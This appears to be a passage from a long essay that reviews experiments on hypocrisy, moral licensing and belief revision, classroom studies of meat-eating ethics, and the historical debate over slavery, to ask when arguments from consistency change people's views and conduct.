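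These penalties put little pressure on people to be consistent, because inconsistency mostly isn't what others object to. People think worse of someone who preaches a rule and then breaks it than of someone who breaks it first and preaches it later, since the second person may have reformed. They also mind a change of position less when they can see the reason for it. SPSP's *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?* reports that a person who reversed a moral stance seemed less hypocritical if observers knew that he had overheard arguments against it.

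Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand proposed in 2017 that people hate hypocrites for sending false signals. Someone who condemns illegal downloading implies that she doesn't do it herself. In one of their experiments, people thought worse of a woman who downloaded music illegally if she had condemned the practice, but not if she had admitted while condemning it that she did it too. She was equally inconsistent either way, but when she admitted it she hadn't misled anybody.

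O'Connor and colleagues defend a broader theory, which Effron and others proposed in 2018, that hypocrites claim moral benefits they don't deserve. One such benefit is a good reputation, so the theory also covers false signals. Another is feeling virtuous, which a person can enjoy without deceiving anyone else.

The two theories make different predictions about people who behave worse in public than in private. Imagine a tobacco executive who secretly gives money to an anti-smoking charity. Because the gift is secret, it can't send a false signal, and his job doesn't make him look virtuous either. But the gift may ease his conscience more than it should. In seven experiments with 3,468 participants, people judged someone like this more hypocritical than a tobacco seller who gave secretly to an unrelated charity, such as one against obesity. They also thought he was trying to relieve his guilt,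 and he seemed hypocritical to them when the gift did relieve it.

This is good evidence that false signals don't account for all hypocrisy, although they probably account for most of what people meet in everyday life. It also gives us reason to doubt that the fear of seeming hypocritical will make people live up to their principles. The executive's gift is the one thing he does that fits the anti-smoking cause, yet people praised such gifts less the more hypocritical the giver seemed.

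On either theory, people can escape the charge of hypocrisy without improving their conduct, by admitting that they fall short or by no longer preaching. The girl avoids it as long as she keeps her opinion of the employer to herself.

But giving up hypocrisy can also lose a person approval. *When Hypocrisy is Rewarded* (2021) reports that people look more kindly on someone who says lying is never acceptable, and then lies, than on someone who says it is sometimes acceptable and acts accordingly. Few of them believed in absolute honesty themselves. Where this holds, announcing a strict principle and breaking it wins more approval than being consistent, which is the opposite of what step 6 requires.

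Observers are also selective about whom they punish. In two studies with 962 participants, Navajas, Deroy and their co-authors (2025) found that people judged environmentally harmful behaviour more harshly when it was hypocritical. The extra penalty was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy, and smaller again when the hypocrite was on the judge's own political side. If the girl's friends all like the employer, they may not hold her inaction against her.

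### Pressure from other people and from within

Batson's participants had little to fear from anyone else, but half of them still flipped a coin behind a closed door. Most of Lin and Miller's participants accepted a flip that they couldn't take back. The researchers would see the outcome, but nobody the participants knew would. *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions*, a brain-imaging study, also provides some evidence of an inner pull. It tracked how people moved a computer mouse while choosing, and found signs of greater conflict when staying consistent with themselves meant giving up a reward.

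So people feel some internal pressure to be morally consistent, and it can make them accept a fair gamble. It is much less effective at making them accept a loss, because an excuse as slight as "I didn't have to flip" is enough to overcome it.

Pressure from other people often makes someone look fair without making them act more fairly. When Batson and his colleagues told participants that the other person would learn how they had assigned the tasks, the share who used the coin rose from about 50 to 80 per cent, but the division of the tasks stayed the same. The other person would hear about the coin but had not seen how it landed, so participants could look fair and still take the better task.

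An audience that can see what people do may have more influence on their conduct. *Effects of the Presence and Behavior of In-Group and Out-Group Strangers* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared how much people reported giving to charity with how much they gave. When strangers from their own group were in the room, the two amounts did not differ significantly. Strangers from another group had less effect. People seem to care most about the opinion of their own group, which in the girl's case may see nothing wrong with how the employer treats the servant.

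Being watched can also backfire. Moral licensing is the tendency to behave worse after behaving well, as if the good deed had earned some credit. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a 2025 meta-analysis, tested whether this credit is mainly with other people or with one's own conscience. Theories about reputation predicted larger effects when people were observed, and the meta-analysis found that observation does make a difference. If the credit were only with one's own conscience, it should hardly matter who had seen the good deed. The girl might criticise the employer at dinner, win her friends' admiration, and feel less need to help the servant.

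On this evidence, when following a principle means giving something up, much of the remaining pressure to follow it comes from other people, who keep objecting after a person has excused herself. But they have to see what she does, share the principle, and be willing to criticise her. They also object less to inconsistency than to people taking moral credit they haven't earned, so their criticism may only teach her to claim less virtue. An agent that nobody could observe or punish, whether a person or a powerful AI, would have only internal pressure to be consistent, and in these experiments that pressure often failed even when the stakes were only a boring task and a raffle ticket.

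## When arguments from consistency change minds

In Batson's coin-flip experiment, nobody challenged the students' excuses, however flimsy. Singer's escalator requires that kind of challenge. Several groups of researchers have tried it by showing people a case that conflicts with their principle or an argument that conflicts with their habits. Some people changed their minds, and some changed what they bought for lunch.

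### Moral consistency reasoning

In 2012 the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar proposed a model of how arguments from consistency work, which they call moral consistency reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Reasoning* lists it among the more optimistic responses to the evidence that people's moral thinking is confused.

Suppose a father lets his son stay out until midnight but wants the boy's twin sister home by ten. When his wife asks why, he says the streets are dangerous for girls. She reminds him that their son is the one who got mugged, and that their daughter always gets a lift home. The father now has opposite reactions to two cases that he himself considers alike in every way that matters. He can keep both curfews without a good reason for either, or he can, as Campbell and Kumar put it, "revise the less tenable response". They think people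 dislike treating like cases differently and often revise their responses as a result.

The father could let his daughter stay out until midnight or call his son home at ten. "Less tenable" might mean harder to defend or less firmly held. Campbell and Kumar need the judgment that is harder to defend to also be the one held less firmly, because their model is meant to describe both how people resolve conflicts and how they should. But if the father worries a great deal about his daughter and cares little about his son's evenings, he will probably call his son home, even if midnight is the better rule for both.

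In their 2022 book *A Better Ape*, Kumar and Campbell argue that people tend to revise their moral views towards equality when they have accurate beliefs about what others are like and how others treat them, and can reason together about those beliefs. The girl might accept the servant's position until she learns that the servant once ran a household of her own.

Their model would also let her skip step 2 of the extension argument, because it compares cases directly and doesn't need a general principle. But the cake is too unlike the servant's position for a direct comparison. She would do better to remember a summer when her parents kept her indoors for no good reason.

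Kumar and Campbell's evidence is thin. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), a critique of their model and similar ones, traces it to three papers on how the order of trolley cases affects people's verdicts. Consistency could explain why people who have just condemned Push also condemn Switch, but so could other things. For example, Push may draw people's attention to the one person who dies, and they may still be thinking about him when they get to Switch. According to the critique, the order moved ratings of Switch in the 2012 study by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. Verdicts about trolleys are also a poor guide to whether people will come to see others as equals.

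The experiments with matched pairs in *Fallible but improvable* are better evidence, and the researchers say their results fit the model. Merely getting people to reflect seems to have less effect. The critique cites a systematic review in which most experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection had no significant effect on moral judgement.

### Principles, facts and verdicts that shift together

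In 2016, Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell proposed a more general model called deontological coherence. They describe a person's principles, factual beliefs and verdicts as a network in which some support each other and others conflict. When a new case creates a conflict, the person adjusts all of them a little until they fit together about as well as they can. A principle can therefore change a verdict, and a verdict can also change a principle or a factual belief.

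A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could lead to either extending or narrowing. The girl can't consistently hold all three of these:

| What the girl believes | How firmly she holds it |
|---|---|
| It is wrong to impose terms that one would refuse for oneself | 5 |
| The employer's control over the servant imposes such terms | 8 |
| The employer's control over the servant is not wrong | 6 |

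If she gives up the belief she holds least firmly, she drops the principle. But suppose she also remembers the summer indoors, is still sure that her parents were wrong, and can explain why only by appealing to the principle. If she dropped the principle, she would then have to give up that judgement too. Suppose this raises the firmness of the principle from 5 to 8. Her least firm belief is now that the servant's position is acceptable, so she gives that up and extends the principle, even though she cares about consistency no more than before.

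In Holyoak and Powell's model, the changes would usually be more gradual. The girl might doubt her principle slightly and also start to think that the employer wouldn't mind such terms himself. Her beliefs would then fit together quite well, though the servant would still need permission to go out. People may distort the facts like this even when they have nothing to gain, because it is the easiest way to make their beliefs consistent.

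### One counterexample

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested what happens when a verdict on a case conflicts with a principle. They asked people how far they agreed that, when lives are at stake, we should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many people as possible. Most people strongly agree, but hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others.

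In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories. For one group, the last story was about the surgeon. The others read a different moral story instead and ended with one unrelated to morality. Everyone then rated the principle on an unnumbered slider, chosen to make their answers hard to remember. Sixty-seven came back about six hours later and rated the principle again. Those who had judged the surgeon agreed with it less than the others, both immediately (d = 0.79) and six hours later (d = 0.59).

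A second experiment, with 117 people who completed both parts, gave similar results. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who hadn't read about the surgeon would rate the principle higher about 82 per cent of the time immediately and 80 per cent of the time after the delay, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Among participants who rated the principle only after the delay, the figure was 67 per cent. This result matters most, because these people had no earlier rating to stick to and nobody had prompted them to reconsider. However, it comes from 53 people and has a p-value of .032.

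Horne and colleagues think a conflict like this is harder to dismiss than an argument from someone else. People who favour the death penalty can find fault with a study showing that it doesn't deter crime, but it is harder for them to reject a verdict they have just reached themselves. This is the best reason to expect arguments from consistency to work where other arguments fail.

The participants narrowed their principle, but the experiment couldn't have detected any other result. They judged the surgeon before they rated the principle, and the researchers didn't test whether people who had endorsed the principle first would judge him more kindly. Some participants may not have changed their minds. Horne and colleagues accept that people may not think of killing when they read "whatever means necessary". If so, the story only showed them what they were agreeing to. Socrates' example of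 the friend who has gone mad works in much the same way.

Horne and colleagues also expect people with strong convictions, especially ones they have expressed in public, to deny that their principle applies to the case, and the girl could do the same.

### Pigs and dogs

Eating meat is a better test of whether people will extend their moral concern, because many people who love their dogs also eat pigs and would have to give up food they enjoy. Horne, Rottman and Lawrence (2021), in *Can coherence-based interventions change dogged moral beliefs about meat-eating?*, showed people internet memes that pointed out moral similarities between dogs and pigs. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that memes can change beliefs about the morality of eating meat. People who see the memes could extend their concern for dogs to pigs, but they could also decide that dogs matter less than they had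 thought. The memes may also work simply by making people feel sorry for pigs, rather than by making them want to be consistent.

Riley (2021) told people that pigs are more intelligent than dogs. This made them expect someone else to judge eating pigs as more wrong, but it didn't change their own judgment, which replicated earlier findings. People evidently understood why the fact mattered, so they had reached step 3 of the extension argument, but they didn't apply that reasoning to their own judgment.

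### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Three philosophers who disagreed about the likely result ran the best test of whether moral arguments change what people do. Peter Singer and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. He had found that philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is bad, but report eating it about as often.

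*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify how much animals suffer on factory farms. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch an eleven-minute film. The other students read and discussed an article by Singer arguing that people should give money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries.

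In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43 per cent of students in the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, because cheaper ones were mostly snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The fall lasted at least several weeks.

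The researchers also sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes. Only a third used them. Of those who did, 10 per cent in each group bought something without meat, so the class made no difference on this measure.

The researchers expected a few students to become vegetarian, but only one clearly stopped buying meat. Many others bought slightly less. Students' agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated only weakly (−0.13) with the share of their purchases containing meat.

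In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tried to find out what had made the difference. The teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat in the first study were all vegetarians, so this time the researchers used mostly non-vegetarians. They showed the film in about half the classes. Everyone in these courses studied the ethics of meat, and the researchers compared the 113 students whose purchases they could track with 226 students who weren't taking the courses.

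| Purchases containing meat | $4.99 or more, before | $4.99 or more, after | All purchases, before | All purchases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 study, class on meat | 52% | 45% | 28% | 25% |
| 2020 study, class on charity | 52% | 52% | 28% | 29% |
| 2021 study, class on meat with film | 51% | 37% | 30% | 21% |
| 2021 study, class on meat without film | 50% | 47% | 30% | 25% |
| 2021 study, students not taking the courses | 52% | 53% | 31% | 30% |

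Students taught by vegetarians and by non-vegetarians reduced their purchases by similar amounts. Before class ended, the teaching assistants also let students pledge anonymously not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In the later questionnaire, 43 per cent said they had taken the pledge and 33 per cent said they had kept it.

### Whether the argument did the work

Reading an article and discussing it calmly was enough to change students' opinions, and the film made no detectable difference. Among those who answered the later questionnaire, 51 per cent in classes with the film agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 56 per cent in classes without it. Pledges were also slightly less common with the film, at 36 per cent compared with 41 per cent.

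The film may have had more effect on what students bought. A rough comparison of the declines with and without the film gives a p-value of about .04 for purchases of $4.99 or more and about .2 for all purchases. Both p-values are too low, because many of the purchases came from the same students. The decline without the film was barely significant for all purchases (p = .047) and not significant for the larger ones. The argument may have mainly changed what students thought, while the film did more to change what they bought, but a sample of 113 students is too small to be sure.

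Even the class without the film included more than an argument from consistency. Rachels also tells readers how factory farms treat animals, and students could see how their classmates reacted. The share of students who took the pledge ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across classes. One teaching assistant reported that before she could leave the room, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2020) suggest that arguments and facts, emotion and social influence may all have played a part, but say it is unclear which aspect of the teaching made the difference.

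Sympathy by itself doesn't seem to explain the results either. *Interventions targeting conscious determinants of human behaviour*, a systematic review, covers two randomised trials in which people had to think about animals' suffering, for example by looking at a picture of a cow and reading that it was going to the slaughterhouse. There was no evidence that this made them intend to eat less meat. People in those trials had to draw the conclusion for themselves, whereas Rachels states it and answers objections. The review also covers trials with messages tailored to people's values or habits, which didn't reduce meat eating either.

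Teaching people reasons to eat less meat doesn't reliably change their diet. *Interventions and Animal Consumption* compared college classes with and without material on animal ethics. Students who studied the material knew more and were less inclined to defend eating meat, but didn't report eating less of it. A study by Jalil and colleagues, described in Schwitzgebel and colleagues' 2021 paper, followed 215 students for an academic year. Some of them had a class on the health benefits of a vegetarian diet and the effect of meat on the climate. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of these students' purchases, then slowly returned to about its old level by the end of the year, though they presumably still knew that meat production affects the climate.

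Singer's argument about charity, which resembles his argument about the drowning child, was even less effective. Students who had read it were less likely to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries than students who had read about meat (−0.33 against 0.04 on a scale from −3 to 3). Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest the students may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up. Giving up $200 a month of restaurant meals, which Singer counts as a luxury, is a much larger sacrifice than buying a cheese sandwich instead of a chicken one.

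### Behind a veil of ignorance

The girl's principle requires her to imagine changing places with others. Rawls proposed a stricter version of this exercise, the veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing whose position they will occupy. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman published seven experiments in which 6,261 people considered moral dilemmas where one option does more good overall. Participants first said what they would want if they didn't know which of the people affected they would be, and then judged an ordinary version of the same dilemma.

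In the Push case, for instance, someone who is equally likely to be any of the six people has five chances in six of being saved if the man is pushed. People who had thought about it this way were afterwards more likely to approve of the push and to choose the more effective of two charities for a real donation. Other experiments in the series suggested that neither practice with probabilities nor ordinary perspective-taking was enough to explain the effect.

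The veil-of-ignorance experiments are some of the best evidence that consistency itself can change people's minds, because participants got no new facts about the people in the dilemma and saw no film to make them feel sorry for anyone. After answering behind the veil, they tended to give a similar answer without it. But choosing one charity over another cost them nothing extra, so the experiments don't show whether people would make a sacrifice to be consistent.

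This is also the reverse of the surgeon result, in which people first gave a verdict on a case and then put less trust in the idea of saving the most lives. In these experiments, people first made an impartial choice and then accepted an act that most people condemn. The two sets of experiments differ in other ways too, but in both, the first answer influenced the second, as it did with the trolley cases and with freedom of speech.

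Reasoning from behind the veil of ignorance doesn't necessarily favour liberty. An agent might free a confined servant because nobody would want to risk being in her position. But if confining one person made a hundred others much better off, the same reasoning could favour keeping her confined.

### When people extend a principle

The students who studied the ethics of eating meat seem mostly to have extended a principle they already held. Hardly anyone thinks it is fine to make animals suffer for no good reason, and some of the students came to apply this to their own diet. But the researchers asked only about meat, not about the principle, so they couldn't have noticed a student who decided that the suffering of chickens doesn't matter much. Horne and colleagues asked about the principle again but not about the surgeon, so they couldn't have noticed anyone who changed their mind about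 that case.

Even so, the difference between the two results makes sense if people give up whichever belief they hold less firmly. Nearly everyone is certain that the surgeon may not kill his patient, but few people have thought about the phrase "whatever means necessary". Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because they expected students' opinions about it to be varied and unstable. People should therefore be more likely to extend a principle when it explains several judgements they are sure of and conflicts with one they have never had to defend. However, this explanation was made after the results were known. A proper test would first measure how firmly people hold each belief, then predict which one they will give up.

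Arguments from consistency are also more likely to change minds when someone answers people's excuses. In two studies described in *Food for Thought* (2020), people took part in a dialogue that challenged their excuses for eating meat. Afterwards they thought less well of meat and were less willing to eat it, apparently because they found the excuses less convincing. The girl would find it harder to picture the servant as contented if a friend kept asking how she knew.

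The meat classes give a rough success rate for steps 3 to 5 when someone else supplies the argument. In the first study, 71 per cent of the charity group did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. The class on meat lowered that to 57 per cent, so it persuaded about one in five of the students who would not otherwise have agreed. In the second study, the figure fell from 63 to 46 per cent among students who answered both questionnaires, a change of about one in four of those who had not agreed. The earlier guesses, that steps 3 and 4 together succeed half the time and step 5 also succeeds half the time, also imply a success rate of one in four. The match may be luck, and an agent without a teacher would presumably do worse.

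Behaviour was harder to change. In the second study, students who agreed that eating meat was unethical still bought it in 35 per cent of their larger purchases, compared with 50 per cent for the other students. But they could follow the argument part of the way, by choosing the vegetarian sandwich on some days and the chicken on others. The girl can't help the servant leave only on some days, so she might do better to start by asking the employer to let the servant go out on Sunday afternoons.

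## The argument against slavery as a test of the step from fairness to liberty

In his 1775 pamphlet *Taxation No Tyranny*, the English writer Samuel Johnson asked why "the loudest yelps for liberty" came from "the drivers of negroes". American colonists were refusing to pay taxes set by a Parliament in which they had no vote, and some said Britain was making slaves of them. Lord North's government had asked Johnson for a forceful reply, according to Harvard Library's *Later Johnson*.

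Johnson fiercely opposed slavery, but his pamphlet was about taxes. In another passage, reprinted in *Selections from Samuel Johnson*, he argues that a man who chooses to move to America can't complain of losing what he left in Europe, including the use of his vote. A slaveholder could therefore have answered the charge of inconsistency by demanding less liberty for himself, without freeing anyone.

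The quarrel is a useful test of the extension argument because the conflict was public and much depended on it. However, it tests steps 3 to 6 better than steps 1 and 2. The girl had to get from a principle about fair terms to a belief in liberty. The colonists already believed in liberty, partly because of philosophers such as John Locke, and only had to extend it to others.

### Extending the principle

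Vermont did this in its first constitution, in 1777. The text, which the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (2024) reproduces, declares that all men are born equally free and have a natural right to liberty. The next sentence begins "Therefore, no male person" and goes on to forbid slavery, with "therefore" marking step 5.

The antislavery clause in Vermont's 1777 constitution protected only men over 21 and women over 18, and it made exceptions for debt and for adults who consented. The Journal of the American Revolution's *The Vermont Constitution of 1777* (2021) credits Vermonters with seeing the contradiction between liberty and slavery more clearly than other Americans. They also had less to lose by banning slavery, since Vermont had few slaveholders.

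The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 also said that all men are born free and equal, but it did not apply this to slavery. Enslaved people had to make that argument themselves. They had already petitioned for freedom. One petition from 1777, quoted by the Faith Angle Forum, reminds the colonists how they resented anyone who tried to reduce them to "a state of bondage and subjection". Slavery in the state ended through lawsuits rather than petitions like this one.

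Elizabeth Freeman had spent about thirty years enslaved in John Ashley's household. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *The Legal End of Slavery in Massachusetts*, a public reading of the Declaration of Independence inspired her to seek her freedom. In 1781 she and a man named Brom sued Ashley. Their lawyer argued that the new constitution made slavery illegal, and the jury freed them both.

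In the same year Quock Walker escaped from Nathaniel Jennison, who caught him and beat him severely. Two lawsuits followed, and the same court heard them at the same time. In one, the jury found that Walker was a free man and awarded him £50. In the other, Jennison won £25 from the brothers who had sheltered Walker, on the grounds that they had lured away his property. Hearing the cases together evidently didn't make the court treat them consistently. The brothers won on appeal by arguing that the constitution guaranteed freedom to all men.

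Massachusetts then prosecuted Jennison for assault. His side tried to justify slavery from the law of Moses (Ahern, 2021). Chief Justice William Cushing could have ruled only that Walker's former owner had freed him, but Teaching American History's *Commonwealth v. Nathaniel Jennison* notes that he went further and ruled that the constitution did not permit slavery. In his charge to the jury, quoted in *The Quock Walker case*, Cushing called slavery a usage that had grown up "for the benefit of trade and wealth", and said that Americans had since come to think differently about natural rights. In his notes he wrote that slavery was "inconsistent with our own conduct & Constitution".

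Cushing's reasoning follows the extension argument closely, but the two slaveholders did not accept it. Ashley contested Freeman's claim and at first appealed, and Jennison fought Walker through three trials. Those who extended the principle were the people who would gain their freedom by it, their lawyers, and jurors and a judge who did not have to give up a slave to reach their verdict. Even then, some people in Massachusetts continued slavery for years under the name of indentured service.

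### Admitting the conflict and living with it

Robert Pleasants, a Virginia Quaker, owned slaves and freed them. In 1773 Patrick Henry, the Virginia politician who would soon become famous for demanding liberty or death, wrote to thank Pleasants for a book against the slave trade by Anthony Benezet, another Quaker.

In the letter *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants*, Henry calls slavery repugnant to humanity, inconsistent with the Bible and destructive to liberty. He then admits that he owns slaves he bought himself, because of "the general inconvenience of living without them", and adds, "I will not, I cannot justify it." He hopes a later generation will get the chance to abolish slavery, and suggests that slaveholders meanwhile treat their slaves leniently.

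Henry got through the first five steps of the extension argument and failed at the sixth. Milestone Documents' *Letter to Robert Pleasants, a Quaker, Concerning Slavery* concludes that he was unwilling to make the financial sacrifice of freeing his slaves. Virginia law made it hard to free slaves until 1782, but Henry still owned slaves when he died in 1799.

Unlike Batson's students, who found an excuse for taking the better task, Henry did without one. He took a little credit for his honesty, describing his confession as a way of paying his respects to virtue. He also thought his case was typical, writing that every thinking, honest man rejects slavery in theory but few do so in practice.

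### Narrowing the principle or giving it up

Other slaveholders and their allies drew a distinction between white and Black people. In *To the Printer*, a 1790 letter to a Virginia newspaper, Pleasants complains of writers who condemn the freeing of Black people without attempting to justify slavery. He says these writers speak of Black people as "an inferior species of mankind". Someone who believes this can still say that all men are born free, while meaning only white men.

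Many opponents of slavery answered that slavery itself had caused any inferiority. But *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* shows that this reply could also become a reason to delay emancipation, because people damaged by slavery might not seem ready for freedom. Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument in a 1796 letter to Pleasants, writing that enslaved people must be educated before they were freed. Monticello (2017) notes that he took no public position on a plan for gradual abolition that another Virginian had just published.

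The French philosopher Condorcet wanted to abolish slavery, but over decades. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson points out in the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson* that he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because anything less violated their rights. She takes the difference as a sign of bias. Condorcet treated the cases differently because he feared that freed slaves would take revenge and that the colonial economy would collapse. But he also expected their former masters, whose rapes and murders he knew about, to teach them how to use freedom responsibly, and it is hard to see how an impartial person could have expected that.

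Slaveholders could also deny that they were imposing terms anyone would refuse. Anderson describes endless volumes claiming that slaves were content and better off than workers in the North. The girl imagines a servant like this, who is glad not to have to make decisions. In the American case, though, the claim could be checked, because slaves kept escaping to the North and no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved.

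By 1861 some defenders of slavery had stopped trying to reconcile it with equality. That year Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy, discussed its new constitution in his *Cornerstone Speech*. He said that Jefferson and most of the other American founders had thought slavery wrong in principle. The Confederacy, he said, rested on "exactly the opposite idea", that Black people were not the equals of white people and that slavery was their natural condition. He granted that the abolitionists' conclusion would follow if their premise of equality were true.

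Stephens was more consistent than Henry, but his position was worse. Henry kept his principle even though his conduct contradicted it, so someone like Pleasants could keep appealing to it, whereas nobody could appeal to Stephens in that way.

The argument from consistency may have helped to produce men like Stephens. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes how the old view of slavery as a tolerable evil broke down as some Protestants attacked slavery more forcefully and others defended it "ever more idealistically". A slaveholder accused of contradicting himself can resolve the contradiction by freeing his slaves or by deciding that owning them is not wrong. But cotton had also made slavery far more profitable by then, so its defenders might have hardened their position without any pressure from abolitionists.

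### Whether argument or resistance ended slavery

Anderson thinks that moral argument by itself seldom moved the people who profited from slavery. She thinks unaccountable power over others makes people especially prone to motivated reasoning. *Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson, 2015) concludes that even the Golden Rule was largely ineffective in the American debate. This matters for the extension argument because the Golden Rule is nearly the same as the girl's principle.

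Resistance did work, according to Anderson. Enslaved people ran away, broke tools and walked off plantations, and she treats each of these acts as a declaration that they did not accept the system. Petitions, boycotts and published testimony added to the pressure. She thinks these actions forced powerful people to listen and gave them information they could not have reached by reflection. Black abolitionists disagreed about how far persuasion could get them. In *Forcing Freedom*, Jackson writes that it felt counterintuitive to some of them not to answer the evil of slavery with violence.

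In a 2014 lecture, Anderson used the example of John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later became a priest and wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". As the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises the story, Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists began to challenge it seriously. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Tam is less sure, noting that Newton may have changed his mind before the campaign began in 1787 and only found the courage to say so in 1788.

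William Henry Brisbane's case better supports the view that argument can change what people do. He was a Baptist minister in South Carolina who owned more than thirty people and edited a newspaper that defended slavery. In 1835 he tried to refute the antislavery arguments of another Baptist, Francis Wayland, but couldn't. Furman University reports that the more he studied the Bible, the less he could reconcile slavery with it. He was arrested twice and threatened by a mob, and he freed his slaves and moved to Ohio. His family and friends scorned him. *Baptists and the American Civil War* reports that in 1863 white people in his home town still called him the most hated man in Beaufort.

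Brisbane's case shows that a person can go through steps 3 to 6 because of an argument, even when doing so requires enormous sacrifice and nearly everyone around him objects. But the argument that persuaded him was more about scripture than fairness. The anger he aroused also suggests that few of his neighbours had gone through the same steps.

Tam agrees with Anderson that argument wasn't enough, but thinks her account doesn't fit Britain, which outlawed the slave trade in 1807. Most of the campaigners were white Britons, though formerly enslaved writers such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano took part. People enslaved in the colonies could not argue with the traders as equals. Tam also thinks the British public already knew slavery was wrong. Even the trade's supporters avoided the moral question and talked about the economy.

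If so, much of the British public was in Henry's position, and the campaign worked at step 6. Tam thinks it worked by making the trade a matter of national honour, so that people who had tolerated it as individuals became ashamed of it as Britons. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had also explained the end of the trade by a change in ideas of honour, though his reviewer in The New York Review of Books reports that knowledgeable friends were highly sceptical. Tam's evidence about what people believed is not very strong either. The arguments that politicians avoided in Parliament show what was respectable to say there, but the wider public may have given slavery little thought.

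Other philosophers give reasoning a larger role. Singer sees abolition as another stage on the escalator of reason. Michael Huemer argues that values in many societies have become more liberal over the centuries, and that the best explanation is that people have been discovering moral truths. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2018) are more cautious. They think people become more inclusive when life is safer and healthier, and that reasoning can then take them further.

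These philosophers can point to the word "therefore" in Vermont's constitution, to Cushing's notes, and to the fact, which Tam accepts, that Parliament did not abolish the trade out of economic interest. But people don't always write down their real motives, and a judge has to give reasons whatever moved him. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, the critique of Kumar and Campbell's model, distinguishes reasoning that changes many people's beliefs directly from reasoning that changes a few people's beliefs, which then spread by other means, such as law or conformity. The slavery case looks more like the second. Wayland convinced Brisbane, but ending slavery in the Confederacy took a war.

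The longer history of slavery is harder to reconcile with Singer's view. People had norms of fairness and kept slaves for thousands of years. Yet according to 80,000 Hours' summary of the historian Christopher Leslie Brown's views, nobody mounted a lasting moral campaign against slavery until the British movement of the eighteenth century. If consistency reliably led people from fairness to liberty, such campaigns should have arisen many times. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the British campaign to circumstances that the American Revolution created.

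### What separated those who extended the principle

The difference arose partly because Vermont gave up little, while Henry would have had to give up a way of life. But Pleasants was also a Virginia slaveholder, and he and Henry agreed that slavery was wrong.

Pleasants belonged to a religious community that had resolved against slavery, and Henry did not. Henry thought this mattered, and told Pleasants that the Quakers' "silent Meetings" had achieved what learned preaching could not. But he also mentioned that some Quakers were lukewarm about abolition, and Brisbane acted despite his community's opposition. People who already disliked slavery may also have been more likely to become or remain Quakers.

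The people discussed here are few and were all chosen because their words survive, so nobody can work out from them how much each factor contributed or how often step 5 succeeds. The examples aren't independent either, since Henry and Pleasants wrote to each other, and Vermont and Massachusetts declared the same rights in nearly the same words. But a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that consistency inevitably leads people who value liberty to value it for everyone, and Henry and Stephens are both counterexamples. Henry saw the conflict plainly and did nothing, and Stephens resolved it by rejecting equality.

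Being near the people one harms doesn't seem to help much, because slaveholders were nearer than anyone to the people they enslaved. Ashley lived in the same house as Elizabeth Freeman for about thirty years. He let her go after she sued him under a constitution that declared all men free. In court, he had to answer her, and someone else decided who was right.

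## Whether more capable agents are pushed toward consistency

Patrick Henry described his own inconsistency clearly, so a sharper mind would not have helped him much. But the people in the park defended the opposite of their own opinions only because they hadn't noticed that the wording on the clipboard had changed. An agent with a better memory and more time to think would make fewer mistakes like theirs.

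A more capable agent could also check its opinions against each other more often. Inconsistent preferences can make an agent waste money or other resources, and a capable agent should learn to avoid this waste. If these pressures are strong, human tolerance for inconsistency may be a limitation that better reasoners would lose.

### The cost of checking

People often fail to connect things they know. Cherniak (1983) gives an example in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that mould causes clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means bacteria aren't growing there. But they did not consider that the mould might be releasing something that stops bacteria growing. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory contamination and the second under microbiological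 theory.

In the model of memory that Cherniak uses, a person can think about only around six items at once. All their other beliefs are in long-term memory, where they hardly interact, so two conflicting beliefs can stay there for years until something brings both to mind. Searching all of memory before every decision would take too long, so people group their beliefs by subject and search only the group that seems relevant. This is quick, but it makes them miss conflicts between groups. The girl probably groups her beliefs about cake with family quarrels, and her beliefs about the servant with how households work.

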